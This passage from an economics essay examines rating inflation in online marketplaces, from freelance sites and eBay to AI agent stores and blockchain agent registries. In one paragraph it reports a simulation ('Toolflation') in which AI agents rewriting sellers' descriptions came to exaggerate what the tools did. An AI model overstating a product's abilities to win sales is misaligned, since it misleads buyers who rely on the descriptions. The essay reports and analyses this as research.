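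In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) show how recommendations can be inflated even when there are no bad sellers. In their model, a product suits some customers and not others, and the platform knows which. Suppose that supplying an agent costs $75. "Flexible" customers value it at $90. "Picky" customers value it at $110 if it suits them and $30 if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. If the platform is honest, picky customers who receive a recommendation will pay $110, but flexible customers won't buy at that price. Now suppose the platform also recommends the agent to a third of the picky customers it doesn't suit. A recommendation then has a three in four chance of being right for a picky customer, who therefore values the agent at $90 on average. The platform can charge $90 and sell to both the flexible customers and the picky customers who receive a recommendation,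 some of whom will regret the purchase.

In this example, suppose buying directly from the developer is worth $10 less to customers because it is less convenient. The platform then profits from inflating its recommendations as long as fewer than 57 percent of customers are picky. If all customers were of one type, it would gain nothing from inflation. As in the trust game, buyers know how accurate the recommendations are, but here the platform profits from inaccuracy even after buyers allow for it, because a vaguer recommendation makes different customers willing to pay the same price.

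Peitz and Sobolev also compare ways of charging the seller. The platform can take a share of the seller's profit, a percentage of each sale, a fixed amount per sale or a flat listing fee. All four lead to the same recommendations, because the platform can always set the fee to capture the extra profit from inflation. In this model, a marketplace that replaced its commission with a listing fee would keep recommending the agent to the same third of badly matched customers.

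## How buyers and sellers push star ratings up

In the models so far, the marketplace decides how flattering its labels are. But customers give the star ratings, which can rise for years even if the marketplace does nothing to encourage it. The most detailed evidence comes from a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found in *Reputation Inflation* that the share of jobs there with a five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

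### Ratings in a freelance market

Employers on the site score each worker from 1 to 5 on skills, quality of work, availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation, and the site combines the six scores into one. It hides each side's rating until both have rated or two weeks have passed, so neither can retaliate for a bad rating with one of its own. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that increase came in the first year.

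Ratings could also have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared them with private feedback, which was less likely to inflate. The site had begun asking employers whether they would hire the worker again, and promised to keep the answers within the company. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Among employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4 percent still gave at least four stars. Almost nobody praised a worker in private and gave a bad rating in public. The site later switched to a private score from 0 to 10. Between June 2014 and February 2015, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly.

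The private ratings covered less than a year, so Filippas and colleagues used the wording of reviews to study the whole period. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. The actual average rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted a rise to only 4.25. The other 0.61 stars, or 67.7 percent of the increase, came from lower standards. That share is probably an underestimate, because employers may also have become more generous with words. Employers also gave more stars for identical phrases. Work they called "terrible" received 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The rise appeared among both new and experienced users, so a change in who was using the site doesn't explain it. In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues conclude more cautiously that inflation accounts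 for "much of" the increase.

### The cost of giving a bad rating

Filippas and colleagues argue that employers inflate ratings because a bad one hurts the worker, and some of that harm comes back to the employer. The worker might complain or refuse to help later, or the employer might simply feel guilty. In their model, an employer whose worker did a bad job lies when

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

where *b* is the value the employer places on being honest, Δ*w* is the future pay the worker loses through a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss the employer feels.

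Suppose a successful job is worth $100. Half of workers succeed 80 percent of the time and the other half succeed 20 percent of the time. If everyone rates honestly, a worker with a good rating can expect $68 for the next job and a worker with a bad rating $32. A bad rating therefore costs the worker $36. An employer who feels a tenth of that loss will give a failed job a good rating unless being honest is worth more than $3.60 to them.

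This explains why ratings are too high, but Filippas and colleagues also want to explain why they keep rising. They suggest that as low scores become rare, each one does more damage, so raters become more reluctant to give them. Their basic model does not produce this spiral. If nearly every employer lies, a good rating reveals almost nothing about the worker, who can then expect only $50. A worker with a bad rating can still expect $32, so the penalty shrinks from $36 to $18 and employers are less tempted to lie. Ratings in the model rise to an inflated level and stay there. A spiral probably requires a scale with more than two steps, on which four stars can come to mean what two stars used to mean.

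In March 2015, the site announced that it would start showing the private scores on workers' profiles. They would appear as an average that changed only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the wording of reviews barely changed. The gap between actual scores and those predicted from the review text grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale and was still widening when the data ended. In the 2019 version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues projected that the average would reach the maximum within about seven years of the change.

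Fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the main reason private scores rose, because the employers were close to anonymous. They probably didn't want to hurt a worker's prospects, although Filippas and colleagues note that workers may also have started asking for high private scores once those scores mattered. The site had introduced private ratings to get more candid answers, and the inflation worked against that aim.

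Filippas and colleagues also obtained data from a competing freelance site, a home-sharing site, a rental market for a durable good and a marketplace for local services. Average ratings rose in all four, but without a second measure of satisfaction they could not tell how much of the rise was inflation. All five marketplaces in the study connect people with other people. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when customers rate a product, because they have less reason to worry about hurting anyone. Earlier studies of Amazon found that product reviews tended to become more negative over time. AI listings probably fall between the two. Few customers would feel guilty about giving two stars to a large company's agent, but they might go easy on a volunteer who wrote a free agent skill.

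### Cheap first sales

A seller can also earn good ratings by charging a low price at first. *Harvesting Ratings* (Johnen and Ng, 2024) models a seller who knows whether its product is good and sells it in two periods. First-period customers leave a good rating if they got enough value for their money to justify the effort. Second-period customers see the rating but not the earlier price, so they can't tell whether a good rating reflects a good product or a low price.

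Suppose a good invoice agent is worth $40 and a poor one $15, the two are equally common, and leaving a rating takes effort that a customer values at $5. The seller of a poor agent can charge $10 at first, collect a good rating and then raise the price, which Johnen and Ng call "ratings harvesting". The seller could instead charge the price of a good agent from the start, but the first customers would feel overcharged and leave no rating, and later customers would take the missing rating as a sign of poor quality. Harvesting becomes less profitable as more sellers do it, because a good rating is then weaker evidence of quality.

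With these numbers, about 28 percent of poor sellers in the model harvest, and 22 percent of well-rated agents are poor. If rating takes only $1 of effort, a poor seller can harvest at a price of $14 and gives up less income, so 46 percent of poor sellers harvest and 31 percent of well-rated agents are poor. Making it easier to leave a rating therefore produces more ratings but makes them less informative. Johnen and Ng apply this to Amazon, which replaced compulsory written reviews with one-click ratings and argued that more ratings would reflect customers' experience more accurately.

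They also cite a field experiment by Cabral and Li, in which eBay buyers received $1 for leaving any rating, good or bad. Negative ratings fell by 22 percent. This fits the model, but the dollar was about a quarter of the purchase price, so buyers may have left fewer negative ratings because it felt like a discount. That would also be a form of harvesting, but it wouldn't show that easier rating was the cause.

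The later journal version of *Harvesting Ratings* adds an established competitor whose quality everyone knows. If too many low-quality newcomers harvest, customers stop trusting newcomers, even those with good ratings. Good newcomers then can't build a reputation and may not enter. Customers benefit from the lower prices harvesters charge at first, but they may end up with fewer good products to choose from.

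### Silent customers and paid reviewers

Ratings can also be too high because unhappy customers often don't leave one. Suppose 800 of an agent's 1,000 customers would give it five stars and 200 would give it one star. The true average is 4.2. If 20 percent of the happy customers leave a rating but only 5 percent of the unhappy ones do, the displayed average is 4.76. That average would rise over time only if customers' rating habits changed, for instance because the developer began asking for reviews right after a successful task.

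Sellers can discourage criticism by replying to it. Proserpio and Zervas, cited by Filippas and colleagues, found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after managers started responding. Proserpio and Zervas think that guests with a minor complaint stay quiet if they expect the hotel to challenge it. Missing reviews probably mattered less on the freelance site, because 82 percent of employers left feedback.

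Some sellers pay for reviews. Amazon sellers run private Facebook groups where they ask people to buy a product and give it five stars in exchange for a full refund, sometimes with an extra payment. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data on these groups by hand and tracked the products' ratings, reviews, prices, advertising and sales rank on Amazon. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a summary of their work, reports that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had high ratings. The full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived increase in the average rating and number of reviews. The researchers then used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the fake reviews from everything else sellers were doing, and found that the fake reviews had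 a large effect on sales.

Fake reviews can also pull ratings down. Luca and Zervas, as summarised by Filippas and colleagues, examined restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had flagged as suspicious. These became more common over time, and restaurants used them to improve their own reputation and to harm competitors. Flagged reviews aren't always fake, so the count may include some honest ones.

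A commission makes paid reviews more expensive. Suppose the developer of the $40 invoice agent recruits a reviewer to buy it and privately refunds the full price. The developer receives $40 from the sale, minus the commission. At 15 percent the review costs $6, plus a little computing and any bonus for the reviewer. At 3 percent it costs $1.20, and on a free listing it costs almost nothing. The marketplace keeps the $6, which gives it a small reason to tolerate paid reviews, but the fee also discourages the developer from buying them in bulk.

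### Stars in the GPT Store

OpenAI added five-star ratings to its GPT Store in March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, tracked GPTs through two independent directories for ten months. In both directories, more than 80 percent of GPTs had no rating. Most of the rated ones scored between 4 and 5, but usually from fewer than ten ratings, few enough that a developer's friends could largely determine the score.

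Popular GPTs had many more ratings and somewhat lower averages. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) looked at the 500 most used GPTs in the second week of March 2024. Category averages ranged from 3.66 for miscellaneous GPTs to 4.19 for programming, well below the 4.85 that freelancers eventually reached. But the rating system was only weeks old, and freelancers' scores had also started below 4.

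Neither study shows that ratings are inflated, because neither compares them with an independent measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues found that GPTs with higher ratings had more conversations (a correlation of 0.56), but this could mean either that good GPTs attract users or that popular ones attract ratings. No later count of this kind appears to exist for the whole store or for the plugin directory replacing it.

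Sellers' AI agents may be a newer source of exaggeration. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market of real tools from Apify in which AI agents rewrote the sellers' descriptions. The researchers asked the agents only to compete, but with every model they tried, the agents came to overstate what the tools did. With one model, the claims became so unreliable that the simulated buyers chose tools by their position in the list. The exaggerated descriptions were used only in the simulation, and the developers' original descriptions had been a good guide for buyers. Exaggeration also does not always raise ratings, because a customer who reads an inflated description may expect too much and rate the tool lower.

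### A registry where almost anyone can rate an agent

Several freelance markets for AI agents, such as ClawGig and ClawTasks, appeared in early 2026. An updated appendix to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes them as cheap to enter, with little verification and basic reputation systems, which makes it hard for clients to identify a reliable agent before it has a track record. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registries on blockchains (shared public ledgers), is an attempt to make such records public. People and programs can use the registries to look up agents and the feedback others have left. The registries handle no sales and take no commission, and reviewers pay only the blockchain's transaction fee.

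*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the feedback in the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The only restriction on reviewers is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers may attach proof of a payment or task, but 98.7 percent of feedback on Ethereum had none, and proof was even rarer on the other two chains. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers there had ever made the type of payment that agents normally use.

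To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each account got its first funds, and flagged accounts that shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without evidence of a transaction or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored feedback from suspect reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
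| Rated agents left with no rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of suspect feedback on agents that kept a rating | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

The flagged share may be too high, since a shared source of funds does not prove collusion. Customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange may receive their first funds from one account. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and tags, which looks much more like automated rating than independent opinion.

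Suspect feedback raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on the other two chains, although the median effect on Base was close to zero. Lower scores need not mean that developers were attacking competitors. Most ratings on BNB Smart Chain fall between 70 and 80, so a batch of automated 75s would lower the average of an agent whose few other ratings were near 100. The registry also has no common scale. In 957 records on Base, reviewers vouched for an agent by entering 1, meaning yes. Averaging one of these with a score of 90 out of 100 gives 45.5, so a favourable review roughly halves the agent's rating. Other reviewers used the same field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

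QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an agent on Base with a "successRate" of 95. In the accompanying note, the reviewer describes checking the agent's registration and description and confirming that it responded, but mentions no completed task. A buyer could easily mistake the 95 for a reliability score.

Manipulating ratings is cheap. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single top rating, which costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, would lift the median agent's average above 90 on each chain. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score. Having many honest reviews offers little protection, because the registry accepts scores far outside the usual range. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

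The standard's designers expected some of this. They warn against averaging everyone's feedback and leave it to outside services to choose which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no system for judging reviewers exists yet. The ratings may still contain some information. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that agents with more blockchain activity tend to have better reputations after adjustment. But activity is a weak measure of quality, and most of the agents' work happens off the blockchain.

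### Reputation from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing reviews with records of what customers paid for, in markets where AI agents buy services from one another. If an agent regularly pays a translation service, the system finds that service's other customers and looks at what else they buy, giving more weight to larger payments. A fraudster can invent thousands of customers who pay each other, but they affect the ratings this agent sees only if they also spend real money at the translation service.

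Ramji and colleagues tested the idea on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. An attacker had to spend 20 percent of the targeted buyers' total spending to push a fraudulent provider up the rankings, compared with 0.9 percent under the usual "customers also bought" method. Anduin's best version also ranked the buyer's next new provider first 23.6 percent of the time, while a ranking by number of customers did so 3.7 percent of the time.

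The protection is proportional to spending, and most of these buyers spend very little. The average buyer in the data paid about $37 over the whole period, and a fifth of that is about $7.50. An attacker hoping to steal passwords or win one large contract could afford to spend much more. Anduin also predicts what a buyer will pay for, which may differ from what serves the buyer well. Customers of a popular agent that secretly copies their records will keep paying it and so keep recommending it. A new provider with no customers gets no rating, even if it is good.

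*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) is designed to limit how much buyers can lose. Participants extend each other a fixed dollar amount of trust, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and can cover the price. A complaint permanently uses up the trust along that chain. Inventing new identities doesn't help a fraudster, because honest participants have extended no trust to those identities, and losses stayed within the limit in tests with 10,000 fake identities. But approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, and the median payment in the Anduin data was one cent, so AgentValve is more practical for larger purchases.

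### Ratings where no commission is charged

None of these causes depends on the marketplace taking a share of sales. Customers on a free hub can also feel sorry for a developer or keep a complaint to themselves, and developers can still ask friends for five stars. Being free may even push a product's ratings up. In Johnen and Ng's model, customers rate value for money, so any free agent skill worth more than the trouble of rating it would earn a good rating. Mediocre free skills could get better ratings than good paid ones.

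Abolishing a commission could also increase fraud, because it would make it cheaper for sellers to get reviews by privately refunding buyers. A commission-free marketplace could make up for this by checking reviewers more carefully, but it would have to pay for those checks out of other income.

High ratings on a marketplace that charges a commission are therefore poor evidence that the commission caused them. Suppose average ratings rise by 0.30 stars on a marketplace that charges 15 percent and by 0.25 on a free one with similar products and customers. Only the difference of 0.05 stars could count as an effect of the commission. Apple's recent fee cuts in China and the European Union allow a more direct comparison, because customers in different regions rate many of the same apps. If the commission encourages Apple to tolerate inflated stars, ratings should rise more slowly where the commission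 fell. But a researcher would have to check that developers hadn't responded to the lower fee by cutting prices, because cheaper apps may earn better ratings without any change in quality.

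## What inflated ratings cost the marketplace

According to the accuracy constraint, a marketplace that inflates its labels too far will lose its buyers and good sellers. Experiments rarely last long enough to observe such a collapse, but economists have looked for its early stages on sites that sell restaurant meals, second-hand goods, holiday lets and freelance work. They found that inflated ratings can increase sales within weeks, while most of the harm appears later or is hard to trace to the ratings.

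### Higher ratings on a food-delivery app

Arslan Aziz, Hui Li and Rahul Telang ran the experiment behind *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* with a large food-delivery company in an Asian city. The company had noticed that its ratings were bunched together. In one neighbourhood, 35 of 48 restaurants scored 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3. More than a year before the experiment, the company changed its display rule to spread the scores out, which also lowered the average. In April 2017 it reversed that change for a fairly isolated neighbourhood of 48 restaurants and kept the lower scores everywhere else. The neighbourhood's average score rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars and the variance fell by 55 percent, although the food was the same.

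The researchers compared the change in orders in the neighbourhood with the change in the rest of the city over the same weeks. This removes the effect of citywide events, such as a two-day disruption that the switch caused. Existing customers in the neighbourhood placed about 3.5 percent more orders than they otherwise would have, but the evidence is weak because chance alone would produce a gain this large about one time in eleven. When the researchers instead compared these customers with a group built to resemble them, they estimated a gain of 5.9 percent, with a plausible range from a 6 percent fall to a 19 percent rise.

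Customers also tried about 7 percent fewer new restaurants, or 25 percent fewer by the second method, and the evidence for this decline is stronger. Aziz and colleagues explain that when most restaurants have nearly the same score, the scores no longer help customers judge unfamiliar restaurants, so customers order from places they already know. This would hurt good new restaurants first. It would hurt the company only later, if fewer good restaurants joined or stayed.

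Aziz and colleagues also conclude that sales became more concentrated among popular restaurants. The better evidence for this is that a standard index of market concentration rose in the neighbourhood after the switch. Their main estimate is weaker evidence. It shows weekly orders rising by about two for every hundred a restaurant had received before the experiment, which is close to the same percentage gain for every restaurant, and equal percentage gains would leave market shares unchanged. The estimated loss for the least popular restaurants was also too small to distinguish from zero.

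The restaurant figures are also hard to reconcile with the customer figures. They imply about 10 extra orders per restaurant per week, or nearly 480 across the neighbourhood. But if 3,753 customers order at the citywide average of 0.64 times a week, a 3.5 percent increase would add only about 84 orders a week, and this smaller figure is safer to use.

Concentration matters to this company because its most popular restaurants had negotiated commissions of little or nothing, while less popular ones paid more. Suppose it handles 1,000 orders of $10, half from popular restaurants that pay 5 percent and half from others that pay 20 percent. It earns $1,250. If inflated ratings raise orders by 3.5 percent but shift the popular restaurants' share from 50 to 53 percent, the company earns slightly less than before. A marketplace that charged everyone the same rate would earn 3.5 percent more.

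After the experiment, the company restored the inflated ratings across the city and eventually the whole country. Its managers knew about the possible costs, but they prioritized increasing orders at that stage of the company's growth.

The experiment covered one city and only four weeks after the change. Aziz and colleagues caution that the extra orders may not last, because customers may learn to discount high scores, and that a sudden jump may affect people differently from a gradual rise. Only one neighbourhood got the higher scores, so a local event in those weeks, such as a competitor's promotion, could also have influenced the result. The restaurants stayed the same, so the experiment did not test what happens when a lenient label attracts worse sellers, which is how the accuracy constraint is supposed to work.

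### Fandango's rounding

Fandango, an American cinema ticket website, also displayed higher ratings than its customers had given. In 2015 the news site FiveThirtyEight compared the stars displayed for 437 films with the averages in the web pages' source code. Fandango displayed ratings in half-star steps and never rounded down. *Ted 2* averaged 4.1 stars but appeared with 4.5, when ordinary rounding would have given it 4. Ratings for 142 films rose by 0.3 or 0.4 stars when they should have been rounded down, 37 films gained half a star and one gained a whole star. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from automated systems, includes FiveThirtyEight's analysis.

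Among the 209 films with at least 30 reviews, the average gain was 0.25 stars. Always rounding up to the next half-star should average about that much, because it adds anywhere from zero to 0.5 stars. The rule would have misled anyone comparing Fandango's ratings with another site's or deciding whether to go to the cinema at all, though it did not put worse films above better ones.

Fandango first told FiveThirtyEight that it always rounded up, and later called this a software glitch. In TheWrap's *Fandango Blames Inflated Movie Scores on Computer Glitch*, a representative said the error was less than half a star, although 38 films had gained at least that much. The company's phone app rounded correctly, which makes a glitch more plausible. Still, a company that sells tickets may be slower to notice an error that raises ratings than one that lowers them.

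Rounding was only part of the reason for Fandango's high ratings. Almost no film had fewer than three stars, and the ratings on the phone app were just as high overall. Fandango's rating was higher than the one on IMDb, a film database, for 79 percent of the films with at least 30 reviews. FiveThirtyEight suggested that people who have just spent $15 and a couple of hours on a film may judge it kindly.

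The accuracy constraint works only if buyers notice the inflation, and they can easily miss small amounts even when the product is easy to judge. Film-goers know within hours whether they liked a film, but no one could detect an extra quarter of a star from a few visits to the cinema. Fandango promised a correction after a journalist had read its source code.

### Customers who leave eBay

When a customer leaves a marketplace after one bad purchase, the marketplace also loses everything else they would have bought there. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied this on eBay in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*. eBay's ratings were too high to be much use to buyers. The median seller had 100 percent positive feedback, and nine in ten had at least 98 percent.

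Nosko and Tadelis therefore used a measure that buyers could not see. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so that a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller. Buyers who had dealt with a low-scoring seller were less likely to return to eBay at all, apparently because they blamed the whole site for one seller's fault. An individual seller has little reason to prevent this, because most of the lost business would have gone to other sellers, but eBay has more reason because it collects fees from all of them.

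The researchers then tested whether eBay could benefit from steering buyers to better sellers. A random group of buyers saw search results weighted toward sellers who did well on the hidden measure, and those buyers were more likely to buy again. This is the most direct evidence that a marketplace paid by commission can gain from sending buyers to good sellers.

At a 15 percent commission, the marketplace earns $6 from one month's subscription to the faulty $40 invoice agent. Suppose the customer would otherwise buy other agents that bring the marketplace $120 in commission. If the bad experience raises the customer's chance of leaving by more than 5 percentage points, the marketplace loses money on the sale on average. A marketplace with loyal customers who buy often has much more to lose than one where most people buy once.

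### Airbnb's attempts to get more honest reviews

If inflated ratings drive customers away, a marketplace that corrects them should earn more. Between April 2014 and May 2016, the holiday-rental site Airbnb tried to correct for guests who don't leave reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed the results for about 655,000 listings that had no reviews when they entered the experiment. If a guest had not left a review after eight or nine days, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review, whether good or bad.

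The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24 to 37 percent and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group received slightly more bookings, but for shorter stays. Neither nights booked nor revenue changed detectably. Fradkin and Holtz guess that the programme cost Airbnb around $250,000.

Later guests did not benefit either. Those who stayed at listings in the coupon group booked an average of 5.51 nights on Airbnb over the following year, compared with 5.59 for guests in the other group. Fradkin and Holtz attribute this partly to the quality of the extra reviews. A guest who gave four stars in return for a coupon had typically had a worse stay than one who gave four stars unprompted. The coupon therefore lowered the average rating but made any given rating more inflated.

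The experiment is a weak test of whether accurate ratings benefit the marketplace, because it barely changed what later guests saw. Most listings soon got a review even without the coupon, and the median listing with the coupon got its first one only six days sooner. Airbnb also hid the star rating until a listing had three reviews, then rounded the average to the nearest half-star, so one more honest rating would often not have changed what guests saw.

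Like the freelance site, Airbnb tried hiding reviews until both guest and host had had a chance to submit one. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) report in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that guests and hosts retaliated less and gave lower ratings, but adverse selection did not fall.

In a blog post about the coupon experiment, Fradkin argues that review systems have hardly improved in two decades partly because companies struggle to measure the benefits of improving them. A change in the number of reviews shows up within days, but a change in customer loyalty can take a year or more, and product teams usually work to shorter deadlines. The researchers had to combine data collected up to two years after the coupon experiment ended. A marketplace could therefore lose customers because of inflated ratings without its managers seeing the connection.

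### Trust in the marketplace's recommendations

A marketplace can also lose the trust that makes buyers follow its advice. Barach, Golden and Horton (2019), in *Steering in Online Markets*, measured this trust on the freelance site that Filippas and colleagues studied. The site scored every job applicant with a statistical model. In the first experiment, some employers saw a "guaranteed" badge on high-scoring applicants, and the site promised to refund up to two weeks' pay if the employer was unhappy. The other employers saw similar applicants without a badge.

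Employers who saw the badge were much more likely to choose an applicant with it. But the share of employers who hired anyone stayed around 36 percent, and total pay did not rise. During the experiment, the site refunded about $110,000 to some 600 users.

In the second experiment, the site labelled the same kinds of applicants either "guaranteed" or "recommended". Employers were equally likely to hire them under either label. Barach and colleagues conclude that employers valued the site's opinion and cared little about the refund. They estimate that a recommended applicant could ask for about 16 percent more pay and be as attractive to employers as one without a recommendation. The site later dropped the guarantee and kept the recommendations, which required no refunds.

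The site's new display may have hidden some of the difference between the two labels in the second experiment, which makes the result less conclusive. Employers at first saw only applicants who qualified for the label, so everyone on that first screen had the same badge. Barach and colleagues consider the display's effect fairly modest.

The site takes a percentage of freelancers' pay, so it could profit by recommending expensive ones. Applicants who qualified for the badge asked for $14.41 an hour on average, compared with $9.89 for the rest. But they were also far more experienced, and the scoring model generally lowered applicants' scores for asking for more. There is little sign here that the site was abusing its position.

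Employers might have trusted the recommendations because the site had been honest with them, but the experiments did not test how they would react if it stopped being honest. Barach and colleagues warn that a marketplace could lose this trust by serving its own interests. They also cite a field experiment by Panniello and colleagues, which found no detectable negative effects when a seller's recommendations took account of its profit margin on each product. Customers may therefore accept some self-interested advice, at least when the recommended products are still reasonably good.

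### What Apple removes

According to Apple figures reported in La Capital's *El App Store impidió posibles transacciones fraudulentas por más de 2,200 MMD* (2026), the company stopped more than $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions in 2025, rejected over 2 million problematic apps and blocked the creation of over 1.1 billion fraudulent accounts. Blocking these accounts should reduce fake ratings and reviews, but people also create them for spam and payment fraud.

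These totals are a poor guide to how accurate the remaining ratings are. Suppose Apple blocks 95 percent of fake accounts. If fraudsters try to open twice as many, Apple will block twice as many, but twice as many will also get through. The published total would look like an improvement even though customers would see more fake reviews. To judge the labels, a buyer would need to know what share of the displayed ratings is fake.

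Jeff Johnson, who makes a browser extension sold in the App Store, thinks that Apple misses easy cases of ratings fraud (Lovejoy, 2026, *'Obvious' App Store ratings fraud going undetected by Apple, says StopTheMadness developer*). Johnson competes with other developers for customers, so he has an interest in stricter enforcement, and one developer's complaint cannot show how common the problem is.

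Apple has a more immediate reason to stop payment fraud than fake ratings. When someone pays with a stolen card, the cardholder's bank usually demands the money back within weeks or months. A fake five-star rating leads to no such demand, and if it persuades someone to buy an app, Apple collects a commission. A store is therefore likely to police payments more thoroughly than ratings, even if it takes both problems seriously.

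### Which costs arrive in time

Refunds and complaints often reach a marketplace within days, and it can trace them to a seller. They are probably the most effective deterrent to inflated ratings, but only for faults that buyers notice and report. On Airbnb, only about 1 percent of stays led to a complaint, and the worst stays were often among those that guests did not review.

Losing customers costs the marketplace more, but the loss takes longer to appear. In the earlier example, a customer who discovers the invoice agent's faults after a month has brought in $6 in commission, while one who takes a year has brought in $72. With $120 of future commission at stake, the marketplace still gains from the customer who takes a year, unless the discovery raises that customer's chance of leaving by more than 60 percentage points. The threat of losing customers therefore weakens with every month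 that a fault stays hidden.

Lawsuits can be expensive for a marketplace, but they are slow and uncertain. *Three customers sue Apple after fake wallet app wipes out their Bitcoin* (Mendes, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a fraudulent cryptocurrency app that allegedly passed App Store review and cost users nearly $2 million. These customers knew they had lost money and which app had taken it. Someone whose data an app had quietly copied would find it much harder to sue. A Federal Trade Commission official told FiveThirtyEight in 2015 that companies must present user ratings truthfully. Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to complain, but they too must first find out about the inflation.

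None of these experiments varied the commission. Aziz and colleagues changed how the company displayed ratings, Nosko and Tadelis changed search results, and Airbnb changed what it offered reviewers. The freelance site's guarantee gave it a financial stake in whether employers were satisfied, but the site used the same scoring rule to choose who was "guaranteed" and who was "recommended", so the experiment could not show whether that stake would have made it choose more carefully. The food-delivery company charged restaurants different commissions, but it negotiated them, and popular restaurants got the lowest rates. If it had favoured some restaurants, a researcher could not easily have told whether the cause was their commission or their popularity.

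The commission alone cannot explain the food-delivery company's change of course either, because it presumably earned commissions both when it lowered its ratings and when it raised them again. The company changed how much it valued immediate growth. A free marketplace trying to impress investors with its number of users could make the same choice.

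## Whether buyers can detect a false safety label

The accuracy constraint stops a marketplace from inflating its labels only if buyers notice that the labels are wrong. In the model, buyers know this, but real buyers have to work it out from their own purchases and other customers' reports. They can do this quickly when a seller often sends the wrong item. A false safety label is harder to detect because the harm it concerns is usually rare, hidden or suffered by someone else.

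### How fast eBay ratings expose a weak seller

In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) simulated how eBay buyers learn which sellers are good. After a seller had made 25 sales and received about 17 ratings, the simulated buyers judged the seller's quality correctly over 95 percent of the time. Hui and colleagues based the buyers' initial beliefs on a survey of 1,000 American online shoppers. On average, the shoppers expected a good experience 88 percent of the time from a high-quality seller and 49 percent of the time from a low-quality one, and they thought about 69 percent of new sellers were high-quality. Hui and colleagues set the rest of the model to match a year of eBay records.

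The simulated buyers learned this quickly even though unhappy customers seldom left a rating. The baseline chance of leaving one is 74 percent after a good experience and 7 percent after a bad one. But the simulated buyers also see which sales went unrated, and they treat a missing rating as a bad sign. Real buyers usually see only a total and a percentage, so they probably learn more slowly.

Buyers quickly learn which type of seller they are dealing with because the two types are so different. By Bayes' rule, each good experience multiplies the odds that a seller is high-quality by 1.8, and each bad one divides them by 4.4. A weak seller disappoints half of its customers, so the evidence builds up within a few dozen sales.

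### Harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses

Suppose a faulty agent skill deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 uses, and a sound one never does. A buyer who starts out 50 percent sure that the skill is sound would be only 50.06 percent sure after 25 uses without an accident, and 51.3 percent sure after 515.

If a fault occurs with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A buyer needs about 3/*p* uses without seeing the fault to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that it is that common.

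| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 25 uses | Chance of seeing it in 515 uses | Clean uses needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 5% | 29,956 |

The median skill on ClawHub has been downloaded 515 times. If each download led to one use, a skill with that many downloads that deletes folders once in 10,000 uses would have a 95 percent chance of never having deleted one.

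Many people use a skill more than once. If 515 people used it every day, they would reach 30,000 uses in about two months, and the fault would occur about three times. The people affected would then have to realise that the skill was to blame and tell others. If they left ratings as rarely as disappointed eBay customers, there would be only about a one in five chance that any of them would leave one. Someone who has lost a folder is probably more likely to complain than someone whose parcel came late, but even then the average would barely move, since one hundred five-star ratings and a single one-star rating average 4.96.

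### Reliability

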